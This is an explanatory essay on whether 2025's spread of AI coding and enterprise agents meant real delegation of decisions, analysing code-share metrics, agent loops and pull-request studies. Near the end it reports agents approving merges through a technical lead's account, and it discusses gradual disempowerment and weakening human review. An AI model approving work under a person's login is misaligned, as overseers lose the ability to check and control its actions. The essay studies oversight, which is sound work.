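# What the 2025 spread of AI coding and enterprise agents showed about delegation

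## What counts as delegation, and why the 2025 figures seemed to show it

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in answer to text) connected to tools that let it edit files, run other programs or send messages. Businesses adopted agents quickly in 2025. *Coding agents* write and change software. *Enterprise agents* carry out other steps of a company's work, such as answering customers or processing insurance claims. Companies published figures on the share of new code that AI wrote, the number of firms running agents, and the share of business use that was "automation". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put this last share at 77% for its *API traffic*, the requests that customers' software sends to a model with no person typing in a chat window. Some readers concluded from such figures that people had begun to hand real decisions to machines.

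That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures alone. A company can truthfully report that AI writes half its code while its people still make all the important decisions, including what the software should do and whether a change is fit to release. Similarly, a secretary can type every letter a manager dictates without running the office. A firm where AI writes only a twentieth of the code has arguably delegated more if it lets one small agent change its prices overnight without anyone checking.

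### Delegation and task assistance

*Delegation* means giving another agent the authority to make choices and not checking each one before it takes effect. In *task assistance*, AI produces work that people specify and then check before it takes effect. A *consequential decision* is a choice that materially affects people, money, rights or critical systems and is costly to reverse. Delegated choices can be trivial, as when a phone sorts photographs into albums and nobody checks the result. A person can also get extensive AI assistance with a consequential decision, such as closing a factory, without delegating it.

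Other writers define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents depart from their users' expectations, defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task, which would cover nearly everything a coding agent does. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero require that delegation assign responsibility and authority as well as divide a job and pass on the pieces, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. This narrower definition better suits an inquiry into whether people gave up decisions. But *Babysitting AI Agents* also points out that older automation worked within a fixed set of actions, whereas an agent interprets vague instructions and so has discretion over how to carry them out. Because nobody specifies a task completely, even work that a person checks at the end contains choices that no person made,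 so the boundary between assistance and delegation is unclear.

Four questions sort out most cases:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the method?
- Who checked the result before it took effect?
- How costly was an error to undo?

Tomašev and colleagues give a similar but longer list of properties, including autonomy, monitoring, criticality, verifiability and reversibility. They point out that nobody can take back a financial trade or an email to a customer, while a draft email harms no one until somebody sends it. They think a person can hand work over without much trust in whoever does it if the result is easy to check, as with code that a machine can formally verify. Ordinary software tests verify less, since a test catches only the kind of mistake that somebody thought to test for.

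Suppose an online shop's software refunds the wrong amount whenever an order used a discount code. A developer using autocomplete finds the faulty line and starts to retype it, and the tool suggests the rest. She reads the suggestion and presses a key to accept it.

A developer can assign an agent a written bug report, and the agent searches the code, works out the cause and opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that someone must accept ("merge") before they enter the project. GitHub, the company that hosts much of the world's shared software, released an agent of this type in May 2025 with several checks on by default. The agent could write only to branches (separate working copies) that it had created. The developer who requested a change could not approve it, and the automated workflows that build and test the software did not run until a person approved them.

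Or the shop may have an agent that watches for complaints, writes a fix and releases it with no review. The first person to check its work might be an accountant a week later, after a thousand wrong refunds have gone out.

| | Autocomplete | Agent proposes the fix | Agent deploys the fix unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Developer | Developer | The firm, by a standing instruction |
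| Who chose the method | Developer, mostly | Agent | Agent |
| Who checked first | Developer, line by line | A reviewer, before the merge | Nobody |
| Cost of undoing an error | Trivial | Small until the merge | High, since money has left |

All of these could produce the same ten lines of AI-written code, so counting AI-written lines would not distinguish them. Autocomplete is plainly assistance, while the unreviewed release is delegation, and the decision delegated is consequential if the sums are large enough. The proposed fix is harder to classify because it is assistance only if the reviewer really reviews it.

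### The right to decide and control over decisions

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents, in companies whose bosses sign whatever their departments send them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, and models how one party can have the first while another has the second.

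A principal (a boss, say) and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike at the outset. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. A principal who learns the payoffs picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. With g(E) as the cost of her attention, her expected payoff is

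EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The middle term covers the case where the principal still has the right to refuse but doesn't, because αB beats nothing and she has no better idea of her own. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. It happens with probability (1 − E)e, and whenever it happens the subordinate has real authority. If e is 0.8 and the principal informs herself nine times in ten, he controls 8% of decisions. If she informs herself only two times in ten, he controls 64%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

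The principal adds attention until the benefit of a little more equals the burden of giving it, or (1 − αe)B = g′(E). That benefit shrinks as the subordinate becomes more diligent or more trustworthy, so a sensible principal checks his work less. She also checks each subordinate less when she has many, because she has to divide her attention among them. Urgency reduces checking too. In a version of the model where investigating delays the project, a short deadline leads her to investigate only briefly, and if α is high enough she approves without any check.

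The 1997 paper applies only partly to AI. Half of it concerns motivation (subordinates put in less effort if the boss keeps overruling them), and there's no obvious reason to expect this of a coding agent. The half about information carries over well, except when a project could be worse than no project. Rubber-stamping is rational in the model because even the subordinate's favourite project is better for the principal than none. But a bad change to a payment system can be much worse than no change, and a reviewer who rubber-stamps it is making a mistake.

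*Nominal approval* is sign-off by a person who does not in practice examine or change what the AI produced. It counts as delegation under the definition above, at least in practice, because nobody checks the choice before it takes effect. It would not count for Aghion and Tirole, who use the word only for a transfer of the formal right to decide.

They also describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost. She then overrules him only when the harm exceeds that cost. An agent that releases code engineers can later roll back works this way. One way they suggest to measure real authority is to count how often the principal overrules the subordinate, though they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

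### Inside a coding agent

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The surrounding program, or *harness*, sends the model the task description. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run a command. If the action is sensitive, the harness may ask the user for permission. It then carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces no more tool calls.

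Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user has chosen none of these steps. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's rival product, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. It then sends a short message that the work is complete, but its main output is often the changed code on the user's machine.

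The permission request is the only point in the loop where a person can check an action before it happens, and it is optional. Robbes and colleagues describe a range, from developers who approve every action by hand to especially trusting ones (or careful ones with isolated test environments) who set the harness to accept everything, usually known as *auto-approve*. The choice often matters little because mistakes in files are easy to reverse. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it. But Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems, such as databases and live deployments. A developer can therefore be approving anything from a spelling correction to the deletion of customer records.

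An enterprise agent often runs on the same software as a coding agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains how a company can build Claude Code's loop into its own applications. But a developer gives a coding agent one task and is usually around when it finishes, whereas a business instructs a customer-service agent once, for thousands of cases it hasn't seen, and the person typing is a customer with no responsibility for the outcome. With nobody there to approve each step, the business decides beforehand what the agent may do. For example, when Claude Code runs unattended and starts in manual mode, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for that approval, typically through a written rule. Most office work also has no equivalent of the pull request, which holds code until someone merges it. A refund or a reply to a customer takes effect at once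 unless the business adds a waiting stage.

### The products that made agents visible

Before 2025, most AI help with programming came as autocomplete or as chat, where the user had to copy the answer into the program. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. It ran in the terminal, the window where developers type commands. OpenAI followed in April with Codex CLI, another terminal agent, and on 16 May with a preview of Codex in the cloud. The cloud version worked on each task for 1 to 30 minutes in an isolated environment, at first with no internet access. GitHub's agent entered public preview on 19 May. Three days later Claude Code became generally available, and Anthropic said the Japanese internet company Rakuten had reported that one of Anthropic's new models spent seven hours reworking a piece of open-source software on its own.

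OpenAI upgraded Codex in September and made it generally available on 6 October. By then, OpenAI reported, nearly all its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and they were merging 70% more pull requests a week. Codex also automatically reviewed almost every pull request at the company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*, OpenAI recommended Codex to customers as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review.

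All this looked like delegation in large part because the makers called it that. Anthropic's February announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, said developers could "delegate substantial engineering tasks", and a few paragraphs later said the tool kept them "in the loop at every step". GitHub's launch notice (2025) invited users to "delegate issues to Copilot", which would then tag them for review. GitHub (2025) used the word again in October, when it extended the agent to amend a colleague's pull request, although the original stayed untouched until its owner accepted the changes. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) described a future in which developers "delegate the rest to agents", but insisted that users manually review all agent-written code before integrating or running it. Used as their makers instructed, all these products provided task assistance, with considerable discretion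 over method.

People may or may not have followed the instructions, which were themselves inconsistent. OpenAI advised users to run several agents at the same time, which puts them close to the position of the overloaded boss Aghion and Tirole describe.

Some of the checks in place in 2025 have since become optional. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets automated workflows run on the agent's changes without a person's approval, because the wait slowed users down. Later in 2026, GitHub let its AI reviewer approve pull requests. Most interactive Claude Code sessions now start in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. These options and defaults don't establish how people work, but they make an approval on a 2026 pull request weaker evidence of human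 review than an approval on a 2025 one.

### Why anyone would worry about it

A mistaken refund affects one shop, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave a reason to care about the total amount of delegation. It appeared in January 2025, just before the products above, and describes how people could lose influence over their societies step by step, without a sudden takeover or any AI system seeking power.

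The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without them. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, that reason weakens. Deliberate acts also lose force, because a strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses in one system then spread to others, as when companies use their economic power to shape the rules that might have restrained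 them. On this argument, people eventually can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to "delegate authority" to AI systems as these become better and faster at decisions about investment or supply, and they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. Their argument depends heavily on the premise that AI will be a superior substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work. If people remain necessary for a large part of that work, they keep their leverage. The argument also depends on how much of institutions' present good behaviour comes from their need for people rather than from law or custom. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions which depended on people have still done abhorrent things, but they hold that the dependence left people some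 influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

Adoption data are relevant to the early steps of this argument. According to the paper, at the time it came out people had handed only a small number of choices to automated systems, such as those that recommend products, trade shares or route goods, and individual humans still guided most economic activity. The figures from the rest of 2025 might show whether this was changing, but job losses and loss of control over decisions need to be assessed separately, because either can happen without the other. If firms come to need fewer programmers, programmers lose wages and bargaining power even where a person approves every change. They would then have a smaller part in the economy although no decisions had been delegated, and the share of code written by AI could be an early sign of this. Whether authority has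 moved as well depends on who checks the work and how serious the consequences of an error are.

Real authority could move to AI agents without anyone deciding that it should. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss in those conditions keeps her formal authority but stops using it. Heavy adoption would be evidence against this worry if people kept rejecting and redirecting a fair share of what the agents produce, and if the hours they spent on review grew with the volume of work.

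## How companies calculate the share of code written by AI

Anyone who publishes a share of code written by AI has to decide what to count in the numerator and the denominator. The numerator might be the characters that developers accepted from an autocomplete tool, the lines that an agent wrote in merged changes, the number of *commits* (batches of edits that developers save to a project's history), or every change in which AI played some part. The denominator might include only finished software, or also scripts that somebody ran once and deleted. Some figures come from software logs, others from a survey or an executive's remark in an interview. Few companies have explained these choices, but Google's engineers have for one of their tools.

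### Google's count of characters

That tool is the autocomplete in Google's internal code editor. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* put the fraction of code that came from the model at 2.6%. By June 2024 the figure was 50%, and Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, explained how they got it:

share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

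Accepted characters come from AI suggestions that the developer accepted. If a developer types 300 characters and accepts another 300 from suggestions, the AI share is 50%. Pasted text counts as neither typed nor accepted, and accepted characters still count if the developer later deletes them.

Developers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three quarters of a second. A person therefore approved, if quickly, all the code that this measure counts as written by AI. Chandra and Tabachnyk write that the author of the code "increasingly becomes a reviewer". This is almost by definition task assistance, however high the AI share rises.

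The result depends heavily on how the formula treats pasting. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, describe the same autocomplete with a different denominator:

share = accepted ÷ (accepted + typed + pasted)

They leave out very large pastes (whole files, or 1,000 characters and up). Over four weeks in March 2025, this formula gave 28.7%, and the version without pastes gave 70.6%. These results imply that of every 100 characters counted, including pastes, developers pasted about 59, accepted 29 from the AI and typed 12. Either formula is defensible, since a pasted passage could be a colleague's old function or something a chatbot wrote a minute earlier. But only the 70.6% figure would lead a reader to think that AI had taken over most of the programming at Google.

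Changes to the tool can also raise the share of code written by AI without giving the software more authority, as two changes at Google did. When Google's engineers began to store suggestions and reuse them as a developer kept typing, the tool showed more suggestions, developers accepted a larger proportion of them, and the share rose by 41% relative to its earlier level. In a later experiment with more than 2,500 developers in each group, the engineers gave the model more of the surrounding code, and the share rose by another 11%.

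### The figures that executives announced

The public mostly heard different figures, such as Google's. On the company's earnings call of 29 October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted". On the 24 April 2025 call, the figure was "more than 30%". Both quotations appear in *Google’s Gemini Code Assist*, a sceptical review of Google's coding product that advises buyers to treat the 30% as unverified. The share was nearly half in October 2025 and, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, reached 75% in April 2026. Google again mentioned review or approval by engineers when it gave these later figures. By Google's account, AI was assisting engineers throughout, although "reviewed" could mean anything from a glance to an hour's close reading.

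Google has not published the formula behind Pichai's numbers. They may be connected to the figures in the engineers' papers, but this is a guess. The engineers' 28.7% for March 2025 is close to Pichai's "more than 30%" the following month, and a denominator that includes pastes would explain why Pichai announced a quarter in October 2024 when Chandra and Tabachnyk had reported half in June. However, Tabachnyk and colleagues don't say that Pichai uses their measure, which covers only autocomplete.

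The original formula, whatever it was, would have needed to change as agents spread. Agents edit files directly, so there are no accepted suggestions or keystrokes to compare. A company that wants to include agents' work has to count lines, commits or merged changes instead. Pichai's April 2026 statement, which gave the 75% figure, also described a shift to "agentic workflows". Some of the rise from 25% to 75% could therefore come from a new counting method, and outsiders can't tell how much.

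Comparisons between companies are harder still, because companies report different measures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had generated between 20 and 30% of code. MobileSyrup (2026) reports this figure and a Meta goal that 55% of engineers' code changes in some parts of the company be "agent-assisted" in the last quarter of 2025. A change might qualify if an agent fixed one line and an engineer wrote the other two hundred. Meta's figure was also a target, which gives engineers a reason to use AI on work where it adds little. For the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta expected 65% of engineers in some teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI, a target that combines a share of engineers with a share of code. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, reported that AI generated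 at least 65% of its new code.

Individual developers gave lower estimates, even under a looser definition. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed those who did. On average, they estimated that AI had generated "or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which compares this survey with Google's figure, concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. Respondents had to rely on memory, and few people remember exactly which parts of their code they typed, but they didn't have a company's incentive to report a figure that would impress investors.

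### Amodei's forecast and Greenblatt's reply

In the argument over Anthropic's share, much depends on a definition that nobody has stated. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it after twelve. In the same answer he said that "the programmer still needs to specify" the conditions of the task, the overall app and "the overall design decision". He was therefore predicting that AI would write the code while people still decided what to build.

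Six months later Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast was wrong only because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was the case "on many teams", though not uniformly. Several news articles applied the 90% figure to the whole company.

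Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He interpreted the forecast in Amodei's favour, as applying only to Anthropic and not to the whole software industry, and still judged that it had failed. He believed AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and roughly 50% across the company. If the count included all code of any use, even scripts that run once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt thought most people who heard Amodei would have assumed he meant merged code.

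Neither man published any data. Greenblatt's 50% is an informed estimate based on Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, one of whom had claimed 90% at a conference. His claim is still better specified than Amodei's because he said what he was counting. He included code that human staff write or might have written, committed to the company's shared projects, and excluded the synthetic data and practice material that models produce for training other models. Amodei gave a range of twenty percentage points one month and said "absolutely true" the next. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the number in an official document and explain how it was measured, which seems like the obvious solution.

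Both percentages could be correct. Suppose an engineer merges 4,000 lines into her company's product in a month, and AI wrote half of them. In the same month, she has AI write 16,000 lines of throwaway scripts to draw charts, convert files and test ideas that she then drops. AI wrote 50% of the code she merged and 90% of the combined total.

| What she counts | Lines by AI | All lines | Share by AI |
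|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Merged code and scripts | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |

In both rows, the same person decided what the product should do and how its parts should fit together. If she stops making charts next month, the broader share drops to 50%, even though she hasn't taken back any authority.

More generally, if AI wrote a fraction *a* of *m* merged lines and all of *s* lines of scripts, the broader share is

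(*am* + *s*) ÷ (*m* + *s*)

which approaches 100% as scripts pile up, whatever happens in the product. With half the merged code by AI, it takes four lines of script per merged line to reach 90%. Greenblatt's vaguer "closer to 90% than 50%" requires anything above 70%, for which two lines of script to every three merged would do. This looks well within reach at an AI laboratory, where much of the work consists of experiments.

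Scripts still matter to delegation because merged code normally passes through a pull request, while a script that runs once often has no reviewer except the person who asked for it. If the script deletes the wrong data, the harm is done before anyone opens the file. Counting merged lines better measures what a company produces, but it leaves out some of the code that people are least likely to check.

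### More code and more software

Greenblatt also doubted that the 90% figure would mean very much if it were true. He guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A commenter objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so a gain of less than four times would be surprising unless standards had slipped badly. This reasoning depends on each merged line being worth roughly what it was before. But the average line can lose value without any fall in standards if much of the code is now tests and minor conveniences that nobody would have bothered to write before.

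Evidence from outside the AI laboratories supports Greenblatt. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code shrank considerably by the time software was released. In four big app marketplaces, they saw a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. They attribute this to delays from human work elsewhere in the chain. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, at a very low 0.25.

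To see what such a number implies, take the textbook formula for combining two inputs, with A for AI effort, H for human effort, and equal weights for the sake of illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, so output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises tenfold while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 26%. Any further increase in AI effort, however large, would add almost nothing. A company in this position could report that AI wrote nearly all its code and still depend on its people for almost any increase in output.

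Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google found a similarly modest gain from a single feature, a tool that edits selected code from a written request. The approximately 36,000 developers who adopted it submitted 17.5% more changes a month than expected from a comparison with 18,000 non-users. The adopters chose to use the tool, so this figure may overstate its effect, although the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

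The pace of releases still depended on people, which suggests that engineers were still making decisions. If they had approved AI's changes without checking them, review would hardly have slowed a release. But the delay might have come from some other human task, such as working out what customers want.

### The share passes 90%

Anthropic's official figures came in 2026. In June the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new production code it merged, as Ghosh (2026) reported in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. In October it amended the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, the amended filing put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase in September at over 90%. Claude therefore reached the share Amodei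 had forecast, but it took about eighteen months instead of the three to six he predicted. Greenblatt had expected it to take nine to fifteen months, so he was also slightly too optimistic.

According to the same filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the daily average for 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reported this as 45-fold productivity, which is a mistake for the reasons above. The 45-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 90%. If AI wrote 90% of 45 times the old volume, the 10% that people wrote would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire 2024 output, including any code written with AI help. It's unlikely that anyone writes that much more by hand. For people to have written no more than the entire 2024 amount, AI's share would have to be at least about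 98%. Either "over 90%" is a considerable understatement, or the filing uses different units for contributions and code.

For delegation, the 45-fold growth in code is more worrying than the 90% share, which would be the same if the total hadn't grown at all. An engineer who could read a day's worth of her own changes in an hour in 2024 would now need 45 hours at the same pace. Some of the new code may be tests or machine-made files that need little attention. Even so, people at Anthropic must be reading faster, reading selectively or leaving part of the checking to software, much as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss did.

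Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This figure is uncertain because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models and humans still supervised the work. But it is a much closer measure of who makes decisions than the share of code Claude wrote, which was 90% at the time.

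### Changes that still needed a person

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a comparable measure in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examined whether AI had begun to speed up AI development. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and reported that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the research. According to Decrypt's news article on these findings, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

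These two facts are compatible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 changes of equal size, of which AI wrote 75 and people wrote 25. If 88 of the 100 needed a person to steer or contribute, at most 12 did not, so at least 63 of the 75 that AI wrote needed a person. A reader could not tell from AI's 75% share alone whether people were involved in most of the changes it wrote or in none of them.

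The DeepMind figure of 88% is better evidence about delegation than a share of code because it is based on whether a person took part in the choices behind a change. A share of code doesn't directly answer any of the questions that separate delegation from assistance, while the DeepMind figure at least bears on who set the goal and who chose the method. It is also a proportion of changes, not lines, so a large amount of trivial code in one change can't inflate it.

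This figure has its own weaknesses. "Steer" could describe an engineer who redesigned the agent's plan halfway through, or one who typed a single sentence and left the agent to make most of the choices about method. The remaining 12% may overstate how many changes went unchecked, since a person may have read and approved a change before it took effect without having steered it. The figure also treats all changes alike. The 12% could consist of routine clean-ups of old code that any engineer could reverse in a minute, or it could include a change to the systems that monitor other agents.

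## What coding agents' traces in public software projects show

Google and Anthropic calculate their shares from code that outsiders can't see, but anyone can open a public project on GitHub and look up which accounts proposed, commented on and merged a change. Coding agents often leave marks in these projects, which researchers outside the AI companies have used to count the projects that use agents and to follow what happened to the agents' pull requests.

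### How researchers find agents

The most visible traces of coding agents are often files in a project's *repository* (its shared store of files and their history). Many developers keep a guidance file there, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for several agents, with instructions on how to build and test the software. Other files hold settings, including which actions the agent may take without asking. Agents can also list themselves as co-author in a commit's message, or work on branches whose names start with "copilot/" or "codex/". Devin, an agent from the start-up Cognition, opens pull requests from its own account.

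Searching for only one of these marks would badly undercount some agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, counted matches across GitHub on 20 October 2025. They found 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's co-author address but only about 21,000 matches for "claude/" branches. For Codex, they found 305 commits with its co-author address and 2.1 million matches for "codex/" branches.

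Even a thorough search misses a lot. Autocomplete leaves no trace, because the developer commits the code under their own name. The same is true when an agent edits the files but the developer commits them by hand. Users can also switch off an agent's co-author line or keep its guidance files out of the shared repository. Searches of public projects don't cover companies' private code.

False alarms seem to be rarer. Robbes and colleagues, whose main study searches for 63 agents, checked by hand about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that their search had flagged. They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests, plus a few per cent of borderline cases such as empty files. They had already dropped CONVENTIONS.md from the search because many projects use that file to instruct human contributors. The study still overcounts when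 a project squashes a pull request's commits into one, because it labels the whole commit as AI-assisted even if a person wrote half of it. A guidance file also shows only that somebody prepared for an agent, and the agent may have written nothing.

### How many projects used agents

The main study covers 128,018 projects, each with at least 10 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found agents' files, or instructions to keep such files out of the repository, in 15,467 of them. They found agents' commits or pull requests in 12,951 of the other 112,551. Together, these 28,418 adopters make up 22.20% of the projects.

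The high estimate of 28.66% includes an adjustment for users who left no visible trace. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If commits reveal the same fraction of users among projects without such files, the corrected count is 12,951 ÷ 0.6103, or about 21,220. This assumes that every project with a guidance file used an agent to write code. Some surely added the file and then lost interest, which would make the correction too large.

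The same group gives a range of 15 to 20% for 2025. Adoption had grown rapidly since March, so most of these projects had used agents for only a few months.

The study counts a project as an adopter if it has a single trace, so a maintainer who tried Claude Code once on a small bug counts as much as a team whose agents write most of its commits. Among projects with agent files and at least ten commits since adoption, 27% had no visible agent commits, and another 32% had them in less than a twentieth of their commits. Only 18% had them in more than a fifth. Adding the projects that Robbes and colleagues detected from commits alone brings the number above a fifth to about 3,550, or just under 3% of the whole sample. Hidden use would raise this figure, but it is far below 22%.

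### What happened to the agents' pull requests

Pull requests are better evidence of who made decisions than guidance files are. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presents AIDev, the main collection of agents' pull requests, which contains 456,535 pull requests by five agents up to 22 June 2025. Codex had opened about 90% of them, although it was only five weeks old. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes an enlarged version with 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025.

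The 2025 study compared 7,122 agent pull requests from projects with more than 500 stars with about 6,600 human ones from the same pool of projects. The figures for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and for Claude Code are each based on fewer than 150 pull requests.

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Undecided | Median hours to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 3.9 |
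| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 6.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 2.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 17.2 |

Copilot's merge rate is low partly because many of its pull requests were still undecided. Even so, people rejected every agent's pull requests more often than they rejected each other's. Developers still had considerable real authority over agents in the first half of 2025, by Aghion and Tirole's measure, the rate of overruling. Some of the rejected pull requests were probably duplicates or abandoned experiments. But developers could also discard an agent's bad work before it became a pull request, and AIDev would not record this.

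People were also more willing to accept agents' work where mistakes do little harm. They merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of human ones, but merged its new features and bug fixes less often than those written by humans.

Most projects had few pull requests from coding agents. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, analysed 25,264 pull requests by Codex, Copilot and Claude Code in 2,361 repositories from May to July 2025. The median repository had one or two in those three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than one contributor in twenty was involved with them. Only 25 projects had more than 36 per person involved, which is an industry figure for a developer's output over the same period, though a few very small projects had several hundred.

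One developer in the AIDev dataset submitted 164 Codex pull requests to a single project between 30 May and 3 June 2025, after submitting 176 without Codex in the previous three and a half years. Working ten hours a day, the developer would have had about 18 minutes per pull request to instruct Codex, read the result and merge it. Many of the changes were probably simple, since only 9.1% altered the code's branching structure, compared with 23.3% of the developer's earlier changes.

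According to Raida and Hou, a single person both reviewed and committed code in 78.9% of the agents' pull requests. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and no human committed anything. They interpret this as close individual oversight, in which the developer modifies the agent's output. However, the 78.9% figure may be an artefact. Codex credits its commits to the user, so a commit that Codex wrote alone can look like a human's. Codex also supplied about 80% of these three agents' pull requests in the dataset before filtering, which is suspiciously close to 78.9%. The study establishes that usually only one person dealt with each pull request, but not that this person changed the code.

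### Who merged the changes, and who looked at them first

Agents were almost never recorded merging their own work. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 agent pull requests, nearly all from 2025, from opening to merge or rejection. Automated accounts made 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges, and a person had already reviewed the change in 33 of them. Chung and Hassan treat the remaining 21 as an upper bound on merges that an agent decided on its own.

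That bound holds only if humans took every action attributed to human accounts. An agent on a developer's machine can use the developer's login, in which case GitHub attributes its actions to the developer. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a small financial software company where 71 of 263 merges in two weeks of 2026 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account. There's no evidence that this was common in 2025, but public data would not have revealed it.

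It is unclear how carefully people reviewed the agент work they merged, since the person who submitted it often also accepted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of human ones.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, measured the share of merged pull requests that had no comment or review from any human other than the author. For pull requests from June and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars, the share was 79.27% in a later version of AIDev and 49.01% in MOSAIC-3M, a separate dataset that also includes human work.

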